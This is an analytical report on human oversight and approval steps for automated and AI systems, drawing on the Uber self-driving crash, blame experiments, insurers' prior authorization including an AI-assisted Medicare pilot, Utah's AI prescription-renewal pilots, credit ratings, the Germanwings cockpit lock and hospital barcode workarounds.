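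Uber suppressed braking because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When a collision seemed imminent and avoiding it required hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the car would slow gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

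The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulated sensors worked perfectly.

That left Vasquez as the main safeguard. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, too close for anyone to prevent the collision. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for five of the last six seconds. She had a real chance to prevent the crash, so this is a less clear case of misplaced blame than the 0.2-second warning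 suggests.

Uber had made that kind of inattention more likely. People monitor a system poorly when it rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew from two people to one, so the driver also had to log events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, even though 18 operators had been caught breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

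The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The board does not assign legal fault, so that decision fell to prosecutors. The local office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). She did not explain why, and she returned the case so that local prosecutors could consider other charges.

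Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver of an autonomous Uber, with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program while a show played on another phone, and that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

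Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, as Fortune (2019) reported, but only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. When Uber resumed testing elsewhere, it had made changes that Vasquez could not have made herself: it had put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and stopped suppressing its own. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

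A reviewer at an approval gate has more control than Vasquez had when the alert sounded, because the action doesn't happen until the reviewer allows it. But the approval leaves a record of who allowed the action and when, which makes the reviewer easier to identify than the designer who decided what the approval request would show.

### Feeling responsible without having control

Reviewers' own sense of responsibility doesn't closely follow their control either. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each one, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

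People with only one permitted action decided fastest and most accurately. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available, so they only had to accept it, and their results are little evidence of good judgement. They also felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups did, and felt that they had understood and caused less of what happened. People with two, four or six options did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy or in how responsible they felt.

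In the tenth emergency, the drone crashed whatever participants did, so that all of them would experience a failure before answering questions about responsibility. People who had a choice of actions felt more responsible than those who had only one, even though their choice could not have prevented the crash.

The single-option condition closely resembles an approval gate, except that refusing did not save the drone, while refusing a coding agent's command usually prevents the damage. Reviewers at approval gates may therefore feel more responsible than the drone experiment suggests. The participants were also not professional operators, and a crash had no real consequences for them.

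A second option was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, so a designer could add a useless one for that purpose. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which would make reviewers feel more responsible without giving them more control.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Blame also depends on what the machine recommended, even when the person makes the same mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When AI wasn't mentioned, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient. That share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

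Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist if they were told how often the AI was wrong when it reported a clear scan. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

In a study published in March 2026, the same group tested whether the radiologist's working method affects blame. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, already knowing about the AI's warning, compared with 53 per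 cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning.

A human-first rule might therefore protect radiologists in court even where it does little to improve their accuracy. But the experiment changed the number of readings as well as their order, so jurors may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice.

Other experiments separate the effect of the AI's advice from that of the treatment itself. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. The doctor had either followed an AI's advice on the dose or rejected it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants and added Germans, including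 doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7:

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI advise it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

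In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the American rating by 1.22 points for either dose, but in 2023 it raised the rating by only 0.42. The two surveys recruited people differently, so public opinion may have changed less than these figures suggest. German doctors clearly favoured a colleague with the AI's support when the dose was unusual, but for the standard dose the difference could easily be due to chance.

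All these experiments used written summaries and asked people for individual opinions. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The results are better evidence that disagreeing with a machine can increase blame than of the size of that increase in court.

### Decisions that protect the reviewer

A reviewer who expects to be blamed has a reason to choose the action that is easiest to defend, even though it may not be the best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that following an AI's advice would harm 4 per cent of patients and overriding it would harm 3 per cent. A harmed patient would win a lawsuit 30 per cent of the time if the doctor followed the AI and 60 per cent of the time if the doctor overrode it. The doctor would then lose a lawsuit over 1.2 per cent of patients by following the AI and 1.8 per cent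 by overriding it, even though overriding it would harm fewer patients.

| | Chance of harm | Chance of losing a lawsuit after harm | Overall chance of losing a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Override it | 3% | 60% | 1.8% |

Overriding the AI is better for the patient but legally riskier for the doctor. If an override doubles the chance of losing a lawsuit after harm, it protects the doctor only when it cuts the chance of harm by more than half. Tobia and colleagues similarly argue, without giving numbers, that a doctor who is confident enough that the advice is harmful should still reject it, because avoiding the harm also avoids the lawsuit.

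Expected blame can also make reviewers too cautious. Suppose a software release is worth $1,000 to a company and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20,000 of damage. The expected damage is $200, so the company should want the release to go ahead. But a reviewer who gets none of the gain and could lose their job over the damage has good reason to refuse. Refusing would be a wrongful block, but it would have little consequence for the reviewer unless someone tracked the benefits lost through refusals.

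A radiologist's decision can be both deferential to an AI and too cautious. If the AI flags a scan that the radiologist thinks is normal, ordering another test avoids the risk of dismissing a correct warning. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up, and everyone pays through higher healthcare costs.

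The mock-juror experiments show why a radiologist might act this way, but they didn't measure whether radiologists do. The bail judges followed lenient recommendations in borderline cases, which is some indirect support, though they may just have found the advice convincing.

Telling jurors an AI's error rates could weaken doctors' incentive to follow it, because a doctor who disagreed with it would be easier to defend. Keeping a record of wrongful blocks could similarly weaken reviewers' incentive to refuse too much.

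### Easy to blame or easy to explain

One response to misplaced blame is to give people more influence over the system's work before they have to answer for the result. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that this makes it harder to tell who was responsible. They describe a human step as an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation for a program that can pause and consult an outside source. Here the outside source is a person. They distinguish three arrangements, which a route planner can illustrate:

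- In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the program continue or stop it. The planner proposes one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it.
- In an endpoint action, the program consults the person once and their answer becomes the result. The planner offers several routes, and the driver picks one.
- In an involved interaction, the person's answers repeatedly influence what the program does next. The driver and the planner work out the timing, the stops and the type of route together.

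Under this scheme, an approval gate counts as trivial monitoring. The reviewer made one decision at the end, so it is easy to establish what they did. But that decision shows almost nothing about how the program reached its proposal.

A program that asks a person many questions is easier to explain, because each question shows part of how it works, but responsibility for a bad result is harder to assign. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, and a bad result may come from several answers together with the calculations between them. A log doesn't fully solve this, because if an investigator reruns the program with one answer changed, it might ask new questions that the person never answered.

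Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. Their formal analysis classifies the arrangements, but the trade-off rests on a more informal argument about the difficulty of tracing causes. Better logs or simpler programs could reduce the trade-off. Identifying the person who gave the final approval is also easier than showing that they deserve the blame.

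One suggestion is that courts could divide liability when nobody can trace the exact cause of the harm. British courts did this for workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Each employer was liable according to its share of the exposure, even though nobody could prove which employer had caused the disease. Working out shares would be harder for an AI system, because a designer's choices and a reviewer's answers have no common measure like exposure to asbestos.

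### Why someone should still have to answer

The risk of misplaced blame is not a good reason to remove people from decisions altogether. Someone who has lost a benefit or a relative still needs a person who is obliged to explain what happened. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described barriers to what she called answerability in computing, such as blaming the computer or spreading the work over so many people that nobody seems responsible. Her example of this "problem of many hands" was the Therac-25. The technicians escaped blame, but so many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to establish which of them should answer for it. A required signature prevents this by identifying at least one person in advance.

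That person needs to know enough to give a useful explanation. A loan officer who has read an application and can change the decision can tell the applicant why the bank refused it. Vasquez could explain why she was looking down, but not why the software waited a second before braking or why Uber had removed the second operator, because other people had made those choices.

A company could make a named reviewer responsible for each decision and a named manager responsible for reviewers' working conditions, including the time they have, the information they see and the system's known errors. Uber had nobody whose only job was safety, and had given safety duties to its head of operations, who had no background in safety management.

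## Dependence on the people who approve

Requiring a signature makes somebody answerable for a decision. It also makes everyone who needs the decision depend on whoever may sign. If any of fifty doctors can approve a treatment, one doctor's refusal or holiday hardly matters, because the patient can go to another. If only one may approve it, that doctor is a gatekeeper, someone whose approval people need and cannot get elsewhere. A gatekeeper can delay, refuse, charge a fee or be unavailable, and this can do three kinds of harm:

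- Scarcity: too few people may approve, so work waits even if all of them are diligent, as when Waymo's cars queued for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout.
- Payment for nominal approval: the gatekeeper charges for a signature that involves little or no checking.
- A single point of failure: everything stops or goes wrong when one person falls ill, leaves or acts in bad faith.

The fee depends mainly on how many people may sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse earns $60,000 a year more from running a clinic than she could earn elsewhere, and that the law requires a doctor's signature, which takes $2,000 worth of the doctor's time. If many doctors are willing to sign, competition should push the fee towards $2,000. If only one doctor is willing, that doctor can ask for almost $60,000 without checking any more carefully.

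The risk that work stops depends on whether approvers can stand in for one another. Suppose each of three approvers is away on 5 per cent of days, independently of the others. If any one of them can approve, work stops only when all three are away, about one day in 8,000. If all three must approve, work stops on 14 per cent of days.

### Insurers' prior authorization

Many American health insurers pay for certain treatments only if they have approved them beforehand, a requirement called prior authorization. Few patients can afford to pay for chemotherapy or weeks in a nursing facility themselves, and patients usually can't change insurers during an illness.

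When a health insurer requires prior authorization, care waits for an answer, as an action does at an approval gate. But a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands wants the work done, while an insurer saves money by refusing. The insurer's incentive is clearest in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to cover mostly older people. The federal health department's inspector general raised this incentive to deny care in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*.

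Insurers approve most requests, and they usually reply quickly. KFF, a health policy research group, found in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that large Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests in 2025. The refusal rate was 14 per cent in Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and 18 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The median reply took about a day.

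In the American Medical Association's *AMA survey* of 1,000 doctors, conducted before the insurers' first deadline for promised reforms, 95 per cent said that prior authorization delays necessary care. They reported an average of 40 requests a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours. About a quarter said the process had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospital stay, permanent impairment or death.

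Both sets of figures can be right. A median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and the insurer starts counting only after the doctor's office has submitted the paperwork. The survey question was whether harm had ever happened, so the results don't give a rate of harm per request. The association lobbies for doctors, who have their own reasons to dislike the rule.

### How many refusals are wrong

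Appeals are the most common evidence of wrongful refusals, but few patients appeal. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. The insurers refused 12 per cent of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those.

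For every 1,000 requests, that makes 120 refusals, about 22 appeals and 21 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 98 refusals. If all of those were correct, about 17 per cent of all refusals were wrong, and if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 95 per cent were. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the true share should be well below 95 per cent. A reversal may also mean the doctor supplied a missing document, in which case the insurer's first decision was reasonable given the information it had.

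The inspector general took a random sample of refusals from 15 large insurers' decisions in 2019, which avoids the bias of looking only at refusals that were appealed. According to the American Hospital Association (2022), 13 per cent of the refusals to cover care were for requests that met Medicare's rules. Most refusals therefore followed the rules, but KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counted 4.1 million full or partial refusals in 2024. If 13 per cent of those were also wrong, that would be more than 500,000 wrongful refusals.

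Some of the worst results came from contractors. One of them, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing facility requests and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers reviewed requests themselves. On appeal, insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's refusals. naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer.

Reversals were less common for other kinds of care. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 43 per cent of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general hadn't considered why plans refused. It also pointed to a 2018 federal report in which most inpatient rehabilitation facilities failed to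 meet Medicare's coverage and documentation rules, as Healthcare Brew reported.

Requiring more approvals doesn't necessarily produce more refusals. In 2024, UnitedHealth's plans received 1.0 requests per member and refused 12.8 per cent, while the insurer Elevance received 3.0 per member and refused 4.2 per cent. For every 100 members, both therefore refused about 13 requests, but doctors filed 200 more requests with Elevance. The extra requirements may still have discouraged doctors from requesting some poor treatments, and the two companies' members may differ.

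### A Medicare pilot that pays for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required approval in advance. In January 2026 it began a six-state pilot called WISeR for treatments it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests using AI. A human clinician must review every refusal, but software may approve a request on its own.

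The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't end in a paid claim. According to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But most people don't appeal, so a company can expect to keep its share of the savings from many wrongful refusals. Low scores for accuracy and speed cut a company's pay by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing the government.

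Patients also faced delays in the early months because the companies reviewing requests weren't ready. The companies were supposed to answer within three days, but in February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. One request in the records that EFF released had waited 83 days. Hospitals in Washington State said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. The contractors blamed a rushed start. Ohio's contractor had warned before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. That would have been better for patients than waiting in a queue, but it would have caught no waste.

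The pilot changed what care people received. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections into the spine than expected and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

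These figures combine refusals, delays and treatments that doctors decided not to request. The lead author, Hannah Neprash, said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but a House committee has voted to cut off its funding. The temporary spending law that left it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Refusals that held up

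An older Medicare programme is better evidence for requiring approval. In December 2014, Medicare began testing prior authorization for repeated, scheduled, non-emergency ambulance trips, aiming to save money without reducing access or quality. KFF reports that the test saved about $650 million over four years and met the conditions for Medicare to extend it nationwide.

Patients and ambulance companies appealed about a fifth of the refusals in 2022 and won 26 per cent of those appeals. Across all the services for which traditional Medicare required approval that year, reviewers refused 28 per cent of requests and lost 29 per cent of appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers refused only 7 per cent of requests but lost more than 80 per cent of appeals. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the reviewing is bad. Medicare had picked services with a record of overuse, so a large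 share of the requests was probably bad. It also pays its regular contractors for the cost of reviewing rather than for refusals.

The comparison can't separate the effect of pay from that of choosing suspicious services, and the two systems handle appeals differently. But it does show that a gatekeeper can refuse often and still be right in most contested cases.

### Laws that let only a clinician refuse

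Several states have responded to insurers' use of AI by regulating who may deny care. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to make any decision to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post by the software vendor Artificer Health, lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states where AI alone may not deny a request for care on those grounds.

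These laws require a human step only for refusals, so patients don't have to wait for a reviewer if the software can approve their requests. Clinicians then spend their time on the requests most likely to be refused, which makes better use of scarce reviewers than requiring them to review every decision. Patients whose requests need review may still wait longer, and an insurer that employs too few clinicians can leave a request undecided unless the law also sets a deadline.

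Under the laws, the clinician also still works for the insurer. Cigna's bulk denials showed that a doctor can sign a denial without opening the file. In 2025, the insurers promised that qualified clinicians would review every refusal made on medical grounds, but only 24 per cent of doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association said this consistently happens.

Review by someone outside the insurer addresses patients' dependence on it more directly. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and marketplace plans don't have this automatic step. In 2025, insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid and 43 per cent in the marketplace. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that the prospect of outside review makes insurers examine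 appeals more closely. The higher rate could also mean that Medicare Advantage insurers' first decisions were worse.

### Doctors who supervise nurse practitioners

Nurse practitioners have graduate training and can diagnose illness and prescribe medicines. Roughly half the American states let them practise independently, and the rest require some form of agreement with a doctor. Where an agreement is required, the supervising doctor has power because the nurse practitioner can't legally practise without it, whereas an insurer has power because it pays the bill.

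The doctor typically approves the working arrangement and may review some patient records later, but doesn't approve each prescription. This is more like requiring a licensed engineer to take responsibility for an AI system than requiring someone to approve each of its actions. It is also the clearest example of people paying for nominal approval. In *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, Martin and Alexander (2019) surveyed nurses with advanced training. Those in rural areas and nurse-run clinics were the most likely to pay for an agreement, often more than $6,000 a year and sometimes as much as $50,000. Nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence that large fees exist than of how common they are.

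The agreement also makes the nurse's work depend on one doctor. If that doctor retires or moves away, the nurse may have to stop seeing patients until another doctor signs. Rural areas, where nurses could do most to relieve a shortage of doctors, have few other doctors to ask.

Comparisons between states suggest that the rules reduce access. Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse Practitioner Independence, Health Care Utilization, and Health Outcomes*, found that after states granted nurse practitioners independence, people had more routine check-ups and made fewer emergency visits for conditions that ordinary care can manage. Kleiner and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that tighter limits on nurses' prescribing raised the price of a child's check-up by 3 to 16 per cent but had no detectable effect on infant deaths. Infant deaths are rare and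 have many causes, so they would reveal only a large difference in quality.

Evidence on quality is more mixed. Mundinger and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York to nurse practitioners or doctors with the same authority, and the two groups' health was similar six months later. But Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, found that nurse practitioners had worse results than doctors in Veterans Health Administration emergency departments, where they could work without supervision. They compared patients who arrived when more nurse practitioners were on duty, and so were more likely to see one, with patients who arrived when fewer were. Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11 per cent longer and had 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions over the next month.

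That supports the doctors' claim to greater expertise, at least in emergencies. But both studies compared nurses with doctors, not supervised nurses with unsupervised ones. Even if a doctor would have treated a patient better, signing an annual contract with the nurse doesn't improve that patient's care. Chan and Chen also found that performance differed more within each profession than it did between the average nurse and the average doctor, so a rule based on job title excludes some nurses who do better than many doctors.

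### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether software can take over prescription renewals, which are scarce for the same reason. Generally only licensed prescribers may renew a prescription, and the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello points out that they usually aren't paid for the work when patients ask by email. In January 2026 the state began a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI questions patients and handles renewals for 191 common drugs. Utah waived its rules to allow this, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

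Of the cases in this report, Utah's prescription renewal pilot is closest to ordinary approval of an automated system outside software, because a doctor sees the AI's recommendation and decides whether it takes effect. The plan is to reduce this review gradually, with doctors checking the first renewals before the pharmacy gets them, then others afterwards, and finally a random sample. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the first stage at 250 patients, while Fortune (2026) puts it at 250 renewals for each category of medicine.

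The stepping back has been slow. In August, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still in its first stage after seven months. The results from the first five months, scaled to 1,000 requests, look like this:

| What the AI did | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
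| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 found this too cautious |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually sided with the AI. At least one of the two doctors accepted each of 97 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. Counting either doctor's agreement is a lenient test, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. The AI can shorten the doctors' work, but renewals will still depend on doctors as long as one must authorise each renewal.

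A second Utah pilot, with the company Legion, covers psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants and has firmer rules for when doctors may reduce their checks. Doctors check the first 250 decisions before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires their rate of agreement to be above 98 per cent in the first stage and above 99 per cent in the second. After that, random samples are checked monthly.

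Doctronic's 91 per cent and 97 per cent would both fail that test, and doctors might fail it too. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as with one another. If that is also true of psychiatric renewals, an AI as good as a typical doctor could remain under full review indefinitely because its reviewers disagree among themselves.

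High agreement would also be weak evidence that rare dangers are absent. If the AI makes one dangerous renewal per 1,000, there is a 78 per cent chance that the first 250 contain none and a 29 per cent chance that all 1,250 contain none. The later samples therefore need to continue for as long as the system runs and concentrate on the patients a mistake would harm most.

Utah's medical licensing board demanded in April that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot, which the board had learned about only after the launch. It argued that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. Doctors have both expertise and a professional interest in this dispute. The state has since formed a working group with the board. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state now also lets another company's AI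 go further and write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors.

### Credit ratings that investors had to have

Utah can waive its own requirement and observe the results. American financial regulators did something similar on a larger scale with credit ratings. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid for the grade. Regulators began writing these grades into their rules in the 1930s. They barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and from 1975 they tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised.

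In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the rating agencies prospered because a good rating had become a "regulatory license". It gave investors permission to hold a bond, or to hold it with less capital in reserve, and borrowers would pay for that permission even if the rating contained no information. The usual explanation for the agencies' success was reputation, since investors would ignore an agency that graded badly. Partnoy disputed this, arguing that the agencies succeeded even though their ratings often lagged behind market prices and gave investors little new information.

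In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, Kisgen and Strahan (2010) studied the SEC's 2003 recognition of a fourth rating agency, Dominion, which had already been publishing ratings. Recognition made Dominion's ratings count under the rules without making them better informed. Where Dominion's rating was one grade better than the other agencies', the borrower's interest cost fell by about 0.39 percentage points. The effect was larger near the grade that separates permitted from speculative bonds. Recognition might also have made investors trust Dominion more, but that would not easily explain why the effect was larger near that grade.

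The rating agencies had the opposite incentive to an insurer's, because they were paid by borrowers who wanted a good grade. According to the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, the agency Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, but it also made rating agencies liable as experts if a bond's prospectus included their rating with their consent. Three agencies refused consent. SEC rules still required the ratings in the prospectuses of many bonds backed by car loans and similar debts, so the refusal stalled new public sales of those bonds. Within days, the SEC let issuers leave the ratings out.

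Less changed in the longer term, and the three largest agencies still issue more than nine in ten ratings, partly because private investment funds and lending contracts continue to refer to them. This is some evidence against the strongest version of Partnoy's argument, since investors evidently find ratings useful, or at least convenient, where no law requires them. Partnoy replied in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) that investors and some regulators still relied on ratings mechanically.

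Replacing a gatekeeper can also weaken the protection. State insurance regulators stopped using credit ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities and paid two investment firms to estimate losses instead. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found that the new estimates predicted losses better than ratings had, but that insurers' capital requirements fell sharply.

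A credit rating covers a whole bond issue, and investors may rely on it in thousands of later purchases. This makes it more like a compulsory safety certificate for an AI system than a reviewer's answer to one request. A bad certificate would do more damage than a bad answer because it would mislead every customer who relied on it.

### The locked cockpit door

Aviation offers an extreme example of the danger of depending on one person. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airliners got reinforced cockpit doors that the pilots control from inside. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside can enter an emergency code in case the pilots are unconscious. The code sounds a buzzer, and the door unlocks after a short delay if nobody responds. But a pilot who suspects a hijacking can refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which disables the keypad for several minutes.

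On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain knocked, called and tried to break in for several minutes before the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A captain at Mozambique's national airline had done much the same in 2013, and 33 people died.

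Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, as American airlines already did. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would come in and could open the door. Letting the pilot back in would then no longer depend on one person, and outsiders would still have no way to enter.

In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. They argued that it had not made flights safer and had created a new risk, because swapping people kept the cockpit door open longer and at more predictable times. The rule also brought more people into the cockpit whom the airline had to trust. European rules instead required psychological assessment of pilots before they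 start work and support programmes for those in difficulty.

Murder by a pilot is so rare that the airlines could not have measured whether the rule prevented any, so they based their decision on a judgement about two very small risks. There are also strong reasons for the cockpit door. It stops passengers from forcing their way in, and if any crew member could override it, a hijacker could use the override by threatening one of them.

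The crash provides no evidence about how well reviewers judge an AI system's actions, because Lubitz was controlling other people's access to the cockpit, not reviewing a machine's proposals. The lock's design is more relevant because it treats silence differently from refusal. A company could similarly let a deputy approve an AI agent's urgent request if the usual reviewer hasn't answered within ten minutes. That would cover illness and holidays, but not a reviewer who deliberately refuses to let the agent shut out an intruder. To handle a deliberate refusal, someone else must be able to overrule the reviewer, which gives the company a second account to protect from attackers.

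## Workarounds, lost skill and weaker safeguards

Once a human oversight step has been in place for a while, users find ways round it, and reviewers may lose the skill they need to judge what they approve. Organisations may also neglect other safeguards because a person is supposed to be checking.

### Barcodes on the door frame

Many hospitals use barcodes to check that a nurse gives the right drug to the right patient. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the prescription. The nurse can override the alert but must give a reason. Although the machine checks the person here, the reverse of an approval gate, nurses are in a similar position to reviewers. Both must complete a step before the work can continue, and the computer can't detect how they completed it.

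*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 types of workaround to barcode checks on medication, found at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings and analysed the computer's records. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, computer carts or belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. When a dose came in several packets, some scanned one packet repeatedly, so they would miss a different packet of the wrong strength. Where a second nurse had to confirm a high-risk drug, that nurse sometimes did so without looking at the drug.

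Most of the causes were practical. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, scanner batteries died, and some computer carts didn't fit into patients' rooms. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them. Nurses were also reluctant to wake patients for a scan.

At four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the medicine barcode check for 10.3 per cent of the medicines they recorded in one month, and the patient check 4.2 per cent of the time. In more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the recorded reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan. This points to faulty labels and equipment more than carelessness, although a nurse who had skipped the scan could give the same reason.

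Override records also miss some of the riskiest workarounds. Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode on the door frame produces the same record as scanning the patient's wristband. Punishing overrides might therefore push nurses towards workarounds that the hospital can't see.

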